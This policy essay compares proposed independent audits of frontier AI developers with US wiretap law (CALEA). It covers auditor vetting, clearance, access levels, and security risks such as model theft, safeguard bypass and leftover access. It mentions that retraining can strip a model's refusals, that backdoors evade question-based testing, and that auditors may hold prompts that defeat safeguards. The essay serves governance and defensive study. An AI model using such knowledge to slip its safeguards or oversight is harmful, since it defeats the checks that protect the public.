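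The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Below AAL-3, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss a determined lie. Audits at the two lower levels therefore assume that the company is basically honest, which is one of the things a skeptical outsider would want checked. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, given some investment. They suggested that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

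An audit's AAL describes how hard the auditor looked, so a high level can accompany a bad result. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertised "an AAL-2 audit" would not be telling its customers what the auditor had found. The levels therefore cannot replace a safe harbor, which settles whether a company has done enough.

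Assurance levels could help with the problem of quiet failures, because an auditor who states the level also admits what the audit could not have caught. A careful reader will not treat an AAL-1 report as evidence that the company has no secret models, but many readers will be less careful. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors never promised that much.

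### Starting before the standards are settled

A supporter of the accord might reply that none of this is a reason to wait, because auditors can begin now and the standards can be developed later.

CALEA's history gives this reply some support. Under section 107(a)(3), a carrier must meet its obligations even when no technical standard exists. In 2006 some companies asked the FCC to link the compliance deadline to events such as the completion of standards. The commission refused, although it acknowledged that standards for newer kinds of broadband did not yet exist. It argued that one firm date would give everyone a clear goal and push them to find solutions sooner, which would especially help smaller carriers. Even without a standard, a carrier that wanted relief from the cost had to show that it had exercised "a high degree of due diligence" in trying to develop its own solution.

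Much of an auditor's work can start on the same basis, because an auditor can check whether a company's claims are true without an outside standard. If a developer says that its safety committee reviewed every release, the auditor can read the committee's minutes. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report without an agreed rulebook, and Brundage and colleagues count that review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. The people who write standards would also learn from early audits what is worth checking.

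But AI auditors lack more than carriers did in 2007. The carriers had no agreed method for some networks, but Congress had already laid down what a carrier must be able to deliver, and the police could tell whether they were getting it. (The requirement was slightly unclear for the internet, because the FCC had left it to standards bodies to work out what counted as call-identifying information there.) In AI, nobody with authority in the United States has decided how much risk from a frontier model is too much. An auditor who starts now can report whether a developer keeps its promises, but has no agreed basis for saying whether the promises are good enough.

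This could reward developers for promising very little. Suppose one company commits to testing its best model for hacking skills every week and misses two weeks in a year. A second company commits to "appropriate testing" and tests twice. An auditor who only compares conduct with promises has to fault the first company and cannot fault the second, even though the first ran 50 tests and the second ran two. Desai's related complaint about the accord is that two developers could satisfy the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigor.

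Her suggested remedies would help somewhat. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods and state what they left out, so that a reader could at least see how little the second company had promised. She also points to a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines SOC 2, an established type of examination, with quarterly technical testing of AI agents. This shows that some standards can arrive quickly, although a standard for AI agents covers only part of what a frontier developer does.

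An auditor who starts work this winter could also list, with almost no extra work, every promise that was too vague to check. That list would be the closest thing in AI to a deficiency petition, a complaint about the standard from someone who has seen the evidence. Under the accord, the list would go to a committee of the company's own board.

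## Vetting: who decides that an outsider can be trusted

A trusted third party (TTP) that carries out wiretaps knows whom the police are listening to, and an auditor at a frontier developer may learn how to get around the safeguards on a powerful model. Either could do serious harm by telling the wrong person. Yet no government agency has to investigate a TTP, and the FCC does not require TTPs to register.

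The carrier decides whether a trusted third party (TTP) deserves trust, and the FCC oversees the carrier. Because TTPs don't register with the FCC, a new firm has to convince only its customers, and the FCC can't remove it from the business if it turns out to be careless.

### What the FCC reviews

The FCC mainly looks at a document, the carrier's security and integrity plan. A carrier must file one before it starts service and a new one within 90 days of a merger, a divestiture or a change to its procedures. The FCC reviews each plan, emails the carrier to confirm acceptance and shares the carrier's contact details with the FBI.

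The FCC's checklist for carriers, *CALEA System Security and Integrity (SSI) Policies & Procedures Plan* (2024), sets out what a plan must contain. The carrier names the senior officer or employee responsible for interceptions, describes that person's job and explains how the police can reach someone at any hour. It states that staff need both legal authorization and the carrier's own authorization to enable an interception. It also describes its record-keeping and commits to reporting security breaches to the affected police agencies within a reasonable time.

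Most of this concerns procedure. The plan lists a contact for the FCC but doesn't explain why the carrier thinks that person is honest. Even the carrier's "own authorization" has little fixed meaning. The federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces define it as the policies the carrier adopts to supervise and control its staff, so whether an employee is authorized depends on those policies.

The checklist doesn't cover whether the carrier uses a TTP, how it chose the firm or who works there. A TTP may even file the plan, so the FCC can receive the description of a carrier's controls from the firm that the carrier is supposed to control. When the FCC proposed to make electronic filing compulsory, the only comment came from Subsentio, which wanted to keep filing for many clients at once. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act Electronic Filing System (CEFS)* (2023) allows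 such bulk filing if each carrier gives permission.

The same order estimates that filing a plan takes 7.5 hours on paper and 5 hours online. A review of that kind can catch a carrier that has no procedures or has forgotten to name a contact, but not a dishonest technician. The 90-day rule also covers mergers of the carrier but not of the TTP, so if somebody buys the TTP, as Subsentio bought Neustar's interception business in 2015, the carrier has to file again only if its own policies or procedures change.

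### The personnel rules the FBI wanted

The FCC at first meant to ask for more. Its proposed rules, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1997), would have required carriers to record the name of every employee who took part in an interception or knew about it. Each employee with access would have signed a statement for each interception, promising not to disclose it. Carriers would have kept the records in a secure place for ten years and drawn up a list of designated personnel. The FCC estimated the cost at $700 per carrier.

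These measures would have made it easier to find out who had leaked a wiretap, but they would have done less to keep likely leakers away from wiretaps, because the proposed rules did not include background checks.

The final rules of 1999 were lighter. The FCC found that some carriers had no security procedures, so it adopted minimum requirements for all carriers. According to the Federal Register's 1999 summary, it declined to go into detail because it did not see its job as "micro-manag[ing]" carriers' corporate policies. A carrier now has to record only the employee responsible for overseeing an interception, not everyone who knew of it.

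The Department of Justice and the FBI asked the FCC to reconsider and adopt stronger measures to "ensure the trustworthiness of the private-company employees" who were doing more and more of the surveillance work. The FCC refused in April 2001, but it encouraged carriers to consider adopting such measures voluntarily and writing them into their plans. The Federal Register summary of the decision, published the following month, does not list the measures the FBI had in mind. Background checks would be an obvious candidate, and the FCC's current checklist for carriers still does not include them.

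The FBI also asked for an automated message that would periodically confirm that a wiretap was working and was on the right person's line. The FCC also declined to require this, though it noted that carriers were free to offer the feature or to charge the police for it. Either measure would have helped make up for the lack of the other, because police who cannot check the people have more need to check the equipment, and vice versa.

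The arguments for leaving personnel checks to carriers were reasonable, but they are weaker for a TTP. A rural telephone company may have known its three technicians for twenty years, and a federal investigation of each would cost money and find nothing. The FCC also said, in response to a related request for a tighter deadline for reporting breaches, that there had been no significant problems to date. But the rural company does not know the TTP's technicians, and one of them could betray wiretaps at a hundred carriers. The FCC still added no personnel checks when it let carriers use TTPs in 2006.

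The FCC has remained wary of reading CALEA as a general security law. In January 2025 it ruled that the act required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, and suggested that a carrier without certain cybersecurity practices could be breaking the law. Ten months later, a new commission withdrew the ruling as legally erroneous, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). The FCC (2025) called the ruling both unlawful and ineffective.

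### Where the government does vet

In other areas of telecommunications, the US government takes a much closer interest in who can be trusted. One example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents. When a court orders a company to help with this surveillance, the company must keep any records of it under security procedures approved by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Approving the procedures is more than the FCC does when it accepts a plan, although this provision does not by itself require an investigation of every employee.

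A committee of federal departments, known informally as Team Telecom, reviews FCC license applications from companies with foreign owners. It can ask the FCC to make approval conditional on the company signing a security agreement. These agreements often require the company to screen staff who can reach sensitive systems and to appoint a security officer acceptable to the government. Some also give the government a say over outside contractors, a power CALEA does not provide.

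The third case involves Neustar, the former TTP. For many years it also ran the database that lets Americans keep their telephone numbers when they change carriers. The police use the same database to find out which carrier serves a number. In 2015 the FCC chose a new administrator, Telcordia, a subsidiary of the Swedish company Ericsson. Security became a large part of the negotiations. Press reports in 2016 said that Telcordia had to rewrite software for the database because a foreign citizen had worked on it. If those reports are right, vetting people after they have done the work can be expensive.

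The government intervened in these cases because its own intelligence secrets were at stake or because a foreign owner was involved. An American-owned TTP that handles only ordinary criminal wiretaps may never face any of these checks. An AI audit is more likely to raise the same concerns, because foreign governments want the models, some of the best auditors are foreign, and some of the evidence on nuclear and biological weapons is classified.

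### Two candidates

A good auditor has to be trustworthy with secrets, competent enough to find the faults that are there, and independent enough to have no reason to hide them. People tend to use the word "trusted" for all three qualities, but a candidate can easily have one without the others.

Suppose a developer needs someone to lead the part of an audit that covers theft of its models. One of the two applicants used to work on the developer's security team. She has a government security clearance, knows the systems well and still owns $2 million of the company's shares. The other is a professor who has never taken money from an AI company and has no clearance.

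The former employee is the safer choice with secrets. Government investigators have already looked into her debts, criminal record and foreign contacts. Her shares give her a further reason to be discreet, since a damaging leak would make them worth less. But they are also a reason not to hire her, because she would lose $200,000 if she reported that a thief could easily copy the model and the share price fell by a tenth. A clearance investigation might not treat the shares as a problem, because it is designed to find out whether she would betray secrets, not whether she would flatter the company.

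The professor would lose nothing by reporting the fault. But nobody has checked whether he is in debt or whether a foreign intelligence service has approached him, and he may keep his notes on a laptop that his children use. He also has a professional interest in publishing what he finds, which is usually good but could be a serious problem here.

Neither the clearance nor the lack of ties shows whether the applicant can do the job. The former employee probably can, although she may miss weaknesses in a system she helped build. The professor may know more than almost anyone about how a model stores information but not know how to check whether a contractor could carry a copy of the model out of a data center.

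Some of these defects are easier to fix than others. The former employee could sell her shares in a day, though she might still feel loyal to her old colleagues. The professor could get a clearance in several months if the government were willing to sponsor him. Learning physical security from the beginning would take him years.

If the developer hires both the former employee and the professor, each can only partly make up for what the other lacks. To protect the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could show it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. This is a sensible precaution, but if the former employee is the only team member with a clearance, the professor will have to take her word for what the material shows. On the questions that matter most, the audit will be only as independent as she is. At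 least one person who sees the material therefore has to be discreet, competent and independent, and whoever decides who can see it has considerable influence over the audit's result.

### Checking people and firms

How much checking a person needs depends on what that person can reach. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and described access ranging from asking a model questions to reading and changing its weights. Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies an auditor would examine, so it has an interest in how strict the controls are. But the paper's principles are uncontroversial and come from ordinary computer security. People should get only the access they need, see only what they need to know, and lose their access when the work is done.

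These principles greatly reduce the amount of vetting an audit team needs. Someone who queries a public model sees what any customer sees, so a background check on that person would be mostly wasted. An auditor who reads the safety committee's minutes should sign a confidentiality agreement and perhaps pass a basic check. Someone who could copy the weights, or who works with an unreleased model whose safeguards are off, should be investigated thoroughly, and again every few years, because people's debts and friendships change.

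A useful benchmark for vetting an auditor is the check the developer requires of its own employees with the same access. If thirty engineers can read the weights after a routine background check, the developer would need to justify a six-month investigation of an auditor who wants to look at them for a week. A slightly stricter check might be reasonable, since the company knows its engineers and can watch them every day, but a much stricter one would suggest that it was trying to keep the auditor out.

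Firms need checks of their own, because a firm can be unsafe even if everyone in it is honest. It may store its working papers with a careless contractor, depend on a foreign investor for its next funding round, or belong to a company that also sells services to a rival developer. Subcontracting requires more checks, since an audit by a consortium of five firms could involve checking five sets of owners and five computer networks. A laboratory that only judges whether a model's answers on biology are dangerous would not need the same scrutiny as the firm that examines the model's weights.

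A change of ownership should also suspend a firm's approval until someone has vetted the new owner. CALEA has no such rule for TTPs, but AI auditors will probably need one sooner than TTPs will. The auditing firms are small and young, and a large accounting or security company wanting to enter the market might well buy one.

### Who should run the checks

The developer is the obvious candidate to vet outside auditors, since it knows what it has to protect and already investigates its own staff. Carriers likewise choose their own trusted third parties.

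Unlike a carrier, though, a developer might prefer a lenient outsider, and it can use security as an excuse to reject a strict one. Suppose an auditor has embarrassed one company, and a second then declines to hire her, citing "unresolved security concerns". The concerns may be real, but nobody outside the company can tell, because explaining them would reveal the secrets it is protecting. Hurel and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem, in which developers restrict access out of concern for security and evaluators lack the information they need.

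A private accreditation body would have less reason to favor lenient auditors. It could check an applicant's identity, employment history, criminal record and investments, and those checks would be enough for most audit work. But it could not search intelligence files, so it might approve someone the FBI was already watching.

### The case for government clearance

The best argument for having the government do the most sensitive checks is its access to those files. It also knows more than any company about how foreign intelligence services recruit people, and it already investigates many people who work for its contractors.

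Some auditors will need a security clearance even if others do not, because they cannot properly judge a developer's claims about nuclear weapons without the classified evidence. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show certain "covered models" to the US government before anyone else. The threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, so an auditor would also need a clearance to check whether a developer had applied it correctly.

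Clearance could even help independent auditors gain access. A single investigation could serve all six companies that signed the accord. A developer would also find it much harder to turn an auditor away on vague security grounds if the government had cleared her to see nuclear secrets.

If an auditor helps a criminal group steal a model, the developer loses valuable property, but the group's victims may lose much more. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on vetting. Carriers that use TTPs have the same problem, because a leak about a wiretap may endanger an informant but only embarrass the carrier. This is one reason to think the FBI had a point in 2001.

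### Foreign experts and the size of the pool

US security clearances are ordinarily open only to US citizens, and AI safety is an international field. Of the 48 people who wrote Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal, nine list affiliations with Oxford, Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute in London or Mila in Montreal. Some of the nine may be American, and some of those at American institutions are surely not. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, which makes it one of the most experienced evaluators.

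The US government can suddenly bar foreign nationals from using frontier models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the government cited national security and disagreed with the company about a flaw that adversaries might use to get past the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily suspended access for all its customers because complying any other way was so hard.

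Read literally, the order also barred British government testers and the foreign members of any audit team. An auditor partway through an examination would have had to finish without its foreign staff or stop.

A ban on foreigners is a poor substitute for vetting. It would exclude a Canadian professor whom investigators had examined for months and found blameless, but admit an American with gambling debts and a grudge. A ban is quicker, and in some emergencies the government may not have time for anything better. As a permanent rule for auditors, it would exclude much of the available talent for a small gain in security.

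The loss matters because each requirement shrinks an already small pool. As an invented example, suppose 400 people in the world could lead a serious examination of a frontier model's safeguards. If half are US citizens, 200 remain. If half of those work for a developer or own a stake in one, 100 remain, and if half of those fail the investigation or don't want to go through it, 50 remain. Six companies that each wanted a team of ten would need 60 people, 10 more than the pool contains.

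The real numbers could be better or worse, and they will change as people enter the field, which Brundage and colleagues want to happen quickly. But anyone who proposes a strict test for auditors should do this calculation first. If too few people pass, developers will compete for them, the same handful will audit every developer, and their shared blind spots will go unnoticed.

The six companies also have only until December 31 to hire their auditors, and a thorough clearance investigation takes months. A company that insisted on a cleared auditor this year could choose only among people who already have a clearance, most of whom got it by working for the government or one of its contractors. In the first round, the developers will mostly vet auditors themselves, as carriers do with TTPs.

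### A veto for the government

The most serious objection to clearance is that it lets the government decide who may audit. If an auditor needs a clearance to work, an official can stop an audit by refusing one or by delaying the application. The official may not have to give a full reason. American courts have been reluctant to second-guess these decisions since 1988, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the power to grant clearances belongs mainly to the executive branch.

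Officials could refuse a clearance for reasons unrelated to security. The US government is a customer of the AI companies and is sometimes at odds with them. RUSI recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the company was designated a "supply chain risk" and sued. If an auditor had been about to report during that dispute that Anthropic's safeguards were excellent, an official who wanted to keep up the pressure would have had a reason to delay the auditor's clearance. If the government liked a company, the same official might prefer to delay a critic's clearance. Officials might also want to keep out an auditor who could come across embarrassing facts about how the government uses a model.

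Even if nobody abused the power to grant clearances, a firm that cannot do business without them would hesitate to annoy the people who hold that power. RUSI observes that some outside evaluators have already begun to lean toward the national-security world to develop their methods alongside government institutes. There is nothing sinister in that, and the institutes are good at the work. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and an auditor who worries about a clearance is not entirely free of political influence.

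The government's power to deny clearance could do harm even though somebody will have a veto over auditors in any case. A defender of clearance can rightly point out that a developer that does its own vetting can exclude any auditor it wants to, and that it has a stronger and more constant interest in the result than the government does. But if the developer keeps its right to refuse an auditor when the government gains one, an auditor who wants to be blunt has to get past both.

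It would be better to require clearance only for the small part of an audit that needs it. An auditor needs no clearance to read the safety committee's minutes, interview staff, test the public product or check whether the company followed its own procedures. Reviewing classified evidence on weapons does require one, and direct access to the weights arguably should too. If the government refuses to clear a member of the team, that person is excluded from the restricted work but can do the rest of the audit. The report can then state that the refusal left a gap, so that readers know about it and the government bears some of the blame.

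This limits the damage without removing it, since a government that wanted to hide something could classify more of the evidence. Rules for the clearance itself would therefore help. RUSI asks who sets the tiers in any system of tiered access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those denied access. For auditors, good answers would include a public list of the grounds for refusal, a deadline for each decision, and an appeal to a panel outside the agency that made it. The panel's members would also need clearances, but they would not need a stake in the audit.

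The European Union offers a partial example. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to carry out those evaluations. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American order's classified threshold. A drawback of the European arrangement is that developers are reluctant to open up to an office that can also punish them.

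The simplest improvement for foreign experts would be for the United States to accept background investigations by close allies. The British government has already vetted people who handle British secrets, and the two countries share a great deal of intelligence. An American official could still refuse a particular British auditor, but would need a reason other than her foreign citizenship.

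## Access: what the outsider can reach and what can go wrong

An auditor who passes every background check can still lose a laptop or type a password into a fake login page. The damage depends on what the laptop or password gives access to. CALEA limits this danger by requiring legal authority, the involvement of a carrier employee and a written record for every wiretap. An AI developer and its auditor have to agree on their own limits.

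### Switching on a wiretap

The central rule, in the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* section, is that activating an interception on a carrier's switching premises requires both a court order or other lawful authorization and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier".

The two conditions guard against different abuses. Requiring an order protects customers from employees who want to listen to calls for personal reasons, and requiring an employee's involvement protects them from police who have an order for one line but want to tap another. "Other lawful authorization" includes emergencies, such as an immediate danger of death, in which federal law lets certain officials start a wiretap and apply for the order within 48 hours.

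The FCC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require a signed record of every interception, "with or without appropriate authorization", so the carrier must also record any illegal wiretap it discovers. The responsible employee may complete the record within a reasonable time after the wiretap begins, and the carrier decides how long to keep it.

An interception may cover only what the order names, which can be difficult to arrange. Landau (2024), in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*, gives the example of a caller who enters a prescription number or instructions for a bank transfer after the call connects. Those digits are content, but digits that dial another telephone through a long-distance service are call-identifying information. The FCC required telephone carriers to have an on/off toggle for capturing all digits entered after a call connects. The police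 may miss a number they are entitled to if the toggle is off, or get somebody's bank details if it is on.

### How far a TTP can act alone

A TTP's technicians are not officers or employees of the carrier. On a strict reading of the rule, somebody at the carrier must personally activate each wiretap, perhaps by pressing a button that the TTP cannot press. On a loose reading, an executive's signature on the TTP's contract counts as the carrier's intervention, and the TTP can then activate wiretaps by itself for years. The loose reading is hard to defend, because the rule applies to "any interception" and a carrier employee has to sign a certification for each one. Usually, an employee approves each order and the TTP does the technical work.

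The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2006) let carriers use trusted third parties (TTPs), but the part that deals with them doesn't mention the employee's intervention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2004), a digital-rights group, had told the commission that the TTP model was "not appropriate".

A carrier might also point to the words "within its switching premises" and argue that the rule does not apply if the TTP captures the traffic at the TTP's own facility. I do not expect this to work in most cases, since something on the carrier's network still has to copy the traffic and send it to the TTP.

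Even when everyone follows the rule, the employee's approval offers limited protection because it comes only at the start, and the equipment then runs by itself for up to 30 days. Telephone carriers have to send call data to the police within eight seconds at least 95 percent of the time, so nobody can review each message first. If a TTP technician widened the settings on the tenth day, the carrier might never know. To prevent that, the carrier would need equipment that blocks any change until a carrier employee approves it.

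An AI developer could copy the rule almost word for word and require a named employee's approval before any outsider opens a session with an unreleased model. This would work well for a contractor that runs tests on the developer's behalf. It would be a problem for an auditor, because the employee could refuse any test that looked likely to embarrass the company. A carrier employee can't refuse a wiretap this way, because a judge has already ordered it. An auditor would have no court order, so its contract would have to list in advance the sessions that the employee must approve.

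### What an AI auditor may need

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define the word in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has, and they propose three access levels (ALs) matched to phrases in the code. The levels describe what an evaluator can reach, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how sure an auditor can be.

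| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the safeguards off | The model's standing instructions; a list of safeguards; brief statements about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see how likely the model was to give each answer, see some of its internal activity, and retrain it on chosen examples | How the internal tests worked; how well the filters perform; how much dangerous material was in the training data | A large jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
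| AL3, white-box | See and change the model's internal activity in full | Complete test reports; controlled searches of the training data; direct access to the filters | A release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters most for rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, that answer would come up often with millions of customers asking questions, but an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that particular answer is without having to see it.

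Retraining can also show whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin lacks the knowledge or was only trained to refuse. If a little extra training removes the refusal and the model gives a good explanation, it already had the knowledge, and someone who stole the model could extract it in the same way.

More access doesn't always produce a better audit, though. Anthropic built an AI agent that audits other models and tested it with 13 different sets of tools. Tools that put many varied questions to the model from outside did best overall. Tools that looked inside the model helped mainly with the easier cases, and the agent often failed to use accurate evidence they found. A skilled human might do better with the same tools, and Charnock and colleagues point out that questioning a model is an unreliable way to find a hidden backdoor. Still, the result is a reason to ask how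 an auditor plans to use white-box access before accepting the risk of granting it.

Time can be the tightest limit on an outside evaluator. The EU code says 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with five days cannot read a thousand pages of internal test reports, so a developer in a hurry could share many documents with little risk of anyone finding a problem in them.

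The three levels were designed for testing models, so they cover little of the company around the model. An auditor also needs to read the records of release decisions and talk to staff in private. An engineer may mention that her team ran a test three times and reported the best score, which access to the weights would not reveal. Interviews carry their own risk, because auditors remember what they learned after their access ends. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

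### Where the risks are

The most detailed map of what could go wrong is the RUSI study of May 2026. Drawing on three online workshops held between October and December 2025, Hurel and colleagues sorted the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of it from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
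- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the work is over

They treat weaponization, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others.

The study then rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. (There are six types of access in the summary, seven in the text, and eight in the full matrix, which separates training data from test results.) The table below lists only the high ratings.

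| Type of access | What the outsider can reach | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The model's replies and refusals | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Weights and internal activity | Theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Retraining; switching off safety controls | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; weaponization; leftover access |
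| Configuration | Standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | Samples and methods | Reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data | Test results and known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections | Code execution; links to other systems | Leftover access |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers and networks | Stolen credentials; leftover access |

Accidental exposure and leftover access each have three high ratings, more than any other danger. Both can happen with an honest auditor, because someone can expose material by mistake or forget to close an account that an attacker later finds. Background checks do little about either, so a developer that spends heavily on vetting and nothing on closing old accounts has its priorities wrong.

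These ratings are expert judgments, not counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some are debatable. The study says that questions and answers, along with evaluation data, carry the lowest overall risk, but its matrix gives configuration no high ratings. The study also leaves out access by government regulators and models that anyone can download.

Most of its examples come from outside AI evaluation, but two are close to the present subject. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had stolen the digital keys of a Salesloft chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records. The thieves used the keys to take large amounts of data. A carrier should fear a similar theft from its TTP, since one trusted supplier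 held the keys to many companies' records.

For each danger, the study suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, for instance, a developer could restrict the evaluator's work with the weights to an environment that blocks copying, log each session, and require the evaluator to destroy any data afterwards. Credentials should expire automatically, and somebody should go through a checklist when the work ends, so that no access is left over.

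In the study, the developer is responsible for every technical control and for reviewing the pattern of an evaluator's questions for signs of an attempt to copy the model. This is sensible security, but it also lets the developer watch the sensitive tests that Brundage and colleagues want hidden from it. A developer that notices an auditor asking about nerve agents could tighten its filter for that topic within days and leave the others unchanged.

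To reconcile security with secrecy, someone other than the developer could hold the logs, or the logs could be encrypted so that the developer can open them only with the auditor's agreement or after signs of a breach. An automatic limit on the number of questions would catch most attempts to copy a model, and nobody would have to read the questions.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into the networks of several American broadband companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, may have had access for months to systems that carriers use to answer court-ordered wiretap requests. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that hackers had copied some information subject to such requests. They had also stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small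 number of people, mostly in government or politics.

A list of wiretap targets is valuable even without the recordings. Landau, a computer security scholar at Tufts University, explains that China can use such a list to learn which of its agents the US government has found and which are still safe. She compares the loss to putting the Soviet spy Kim Philby in charge of the FBI's Russian counterintelligence.

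Landau thought the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, but she was writing before any technical details were public. Reason (2024) quotes two EFF staff members who said that the path for police access was "apparently compromised". Neither statement settles whether the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or found them once inside. CALEA made the break-in possible in the first case and made an ordinary break-in much more harmful in the second. The second case is still serious, even though carriers would have to keep some record of wiretaps under any law.

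Landau also suggested that, since the hackers had apparently compromised several carriers, they may have started with one of the TTPs that smaller carriers use. She named no firm and cited no evidence beyond the number of carriers, so this remains only a possibility. But a breach of one intermediary can expose many of its clients, as the theft of Salesloft's keys showed the following year.

Matt Blaze, another computer security expert, told a House committee in April 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that wiretaps used to involve a human and no longer do. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes his testimony that CALEA's requirements have changed little in three decades, while the networks that carry them out have changed radically. The law still requires an employee to intervene, but a hacker who controls the software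 can skip the step where it waits for the employee. How well the rule protects customers therefore depends on how secure the carrier's computers are.

In its short-lived ruling of January 2025, the FCC tried to use the activation rule to close this gap. It argued that if a carrier must "ensure" that nobody can start a wiretap without an order and an employee, it must also keep out hackers who could start one without either. That is a fair reading of "ensure", but the rule covers only interceptions on the carrier's switching premises and doesn't mention passwords, software updates or any other security practice. When the FCC withdrew the ruling, carriers were left with the activation rule and the duty to report compromised wiretaps.

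### Landau's case against built-in access

Landau (2005) warned in *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet*, long before Salt Typhoon, that extending CALEA to internet telephony would create national security risks. She argues that a system built to give authorized people access also gives attackers a target, and that they will eventually break in.

Landau gives three examples of security problems in systems built for wiretapping. In Greece, somebody planted rogue software on a telephone switch with a built-in wiretapping interface modeled on CALEA's requirements. For ten months the software tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. In 2010 an IBM researcher examined Cisco's published design for wiretapping internet traffic and found that unauthorized people could use it to intercept communications. A former technical director at the National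 Security Agency told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested.

The FCC was not looking for such problems. Landau met its staff in 2011 to ask whether they considered how an attacker might use the switches, and for most of the meeting she could not get them to understand the question. Near the end, someone said, "Oh my God, we never thought about this."

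Part of the trouble was that nobody had much reason to make the wiretapping software secure. Landau quotes an observation from her earlier work with Blaze and Steven Bellovin that internet-telephone companies do not rely on this software in their normal business and are unlikely to pay for a very secure version. The people most likely to find a hole are criminals and spies, who would not report it.

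A defender of AI audits can reply that audit access need not resemble a wiretap system. CALEA requires networks across the country to have a wiretap capability ready at all times, whereas an auditor can visit for a month, use an account that closes automatically and see only what the audit requires. The work can take place in a locked room at the developer's office, on the developer's machines. Even with white-box access, the auditor can study the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer also has a strong reason to secure this arrangement, since it would be the first to suffer if somebody stole the model.

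This is a good reply for an annual audit. Four weeks of access exposes the developer's systems to attackers for about 8 percent of the year, provided the developer actually shuts off the access afterwards. If the developer leaves the special server and its software in place between visits to avoid rebuilding them, an attacker has all year to find a way in.

It also covers only the developer's side. The auditor leaves with notes, test results and perhaps a list of prompts that get past the model's safeguards. If the same firm audits three developers, its files reveal the weaknesses of all three, much as a carrier's wiretap list reveals whom the government suspects. The auditor should therefore leave the most dangerous material with the developer, in a sealed file that neither can open alone, and keep only what it needs to defend its conclusions.

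### Continuous audits

The reply gets weaker as audits become more frequent. The higher AI Assurance Levels call for continuous monitoring, so the auditor needs a permanent connection to the developer's systems. That connection is probably automated, and most of the time nobody will be watching it. Landau worries about these same features in wiretap systems.

An auditor who worked at the developer's office could inspect the systems every week on the developer's own machines, without a permanent remote connection for attackers to target. This would take more people than a remote connection, and an auditor who works alongside the engineers every day may find it harder to criticize them.

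Another possibility is for the developer's systems to send the auditor a short signed message every day, without giving the auditor access to those systems. The message could confirm, for example, that customers are using the same version of a model that the auditor tested. An attacker who took over the auditor's computers could not use the messages to get into the developer's. But the developer writes the messages, so they are useful only if the auditor sometimes makes unannounced visits to check them.

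If a continuous connection is unavoidable, Landau's advice for wiretap systems would suit it. She recommends requiring two people to enable access, giving users physical security keys, and keeping the controls separate from other software. Above all, she wants engineers to attack the system before it goes into use and keep attacking it afterwards. A developer could give that job to a team that did not help build the connection.

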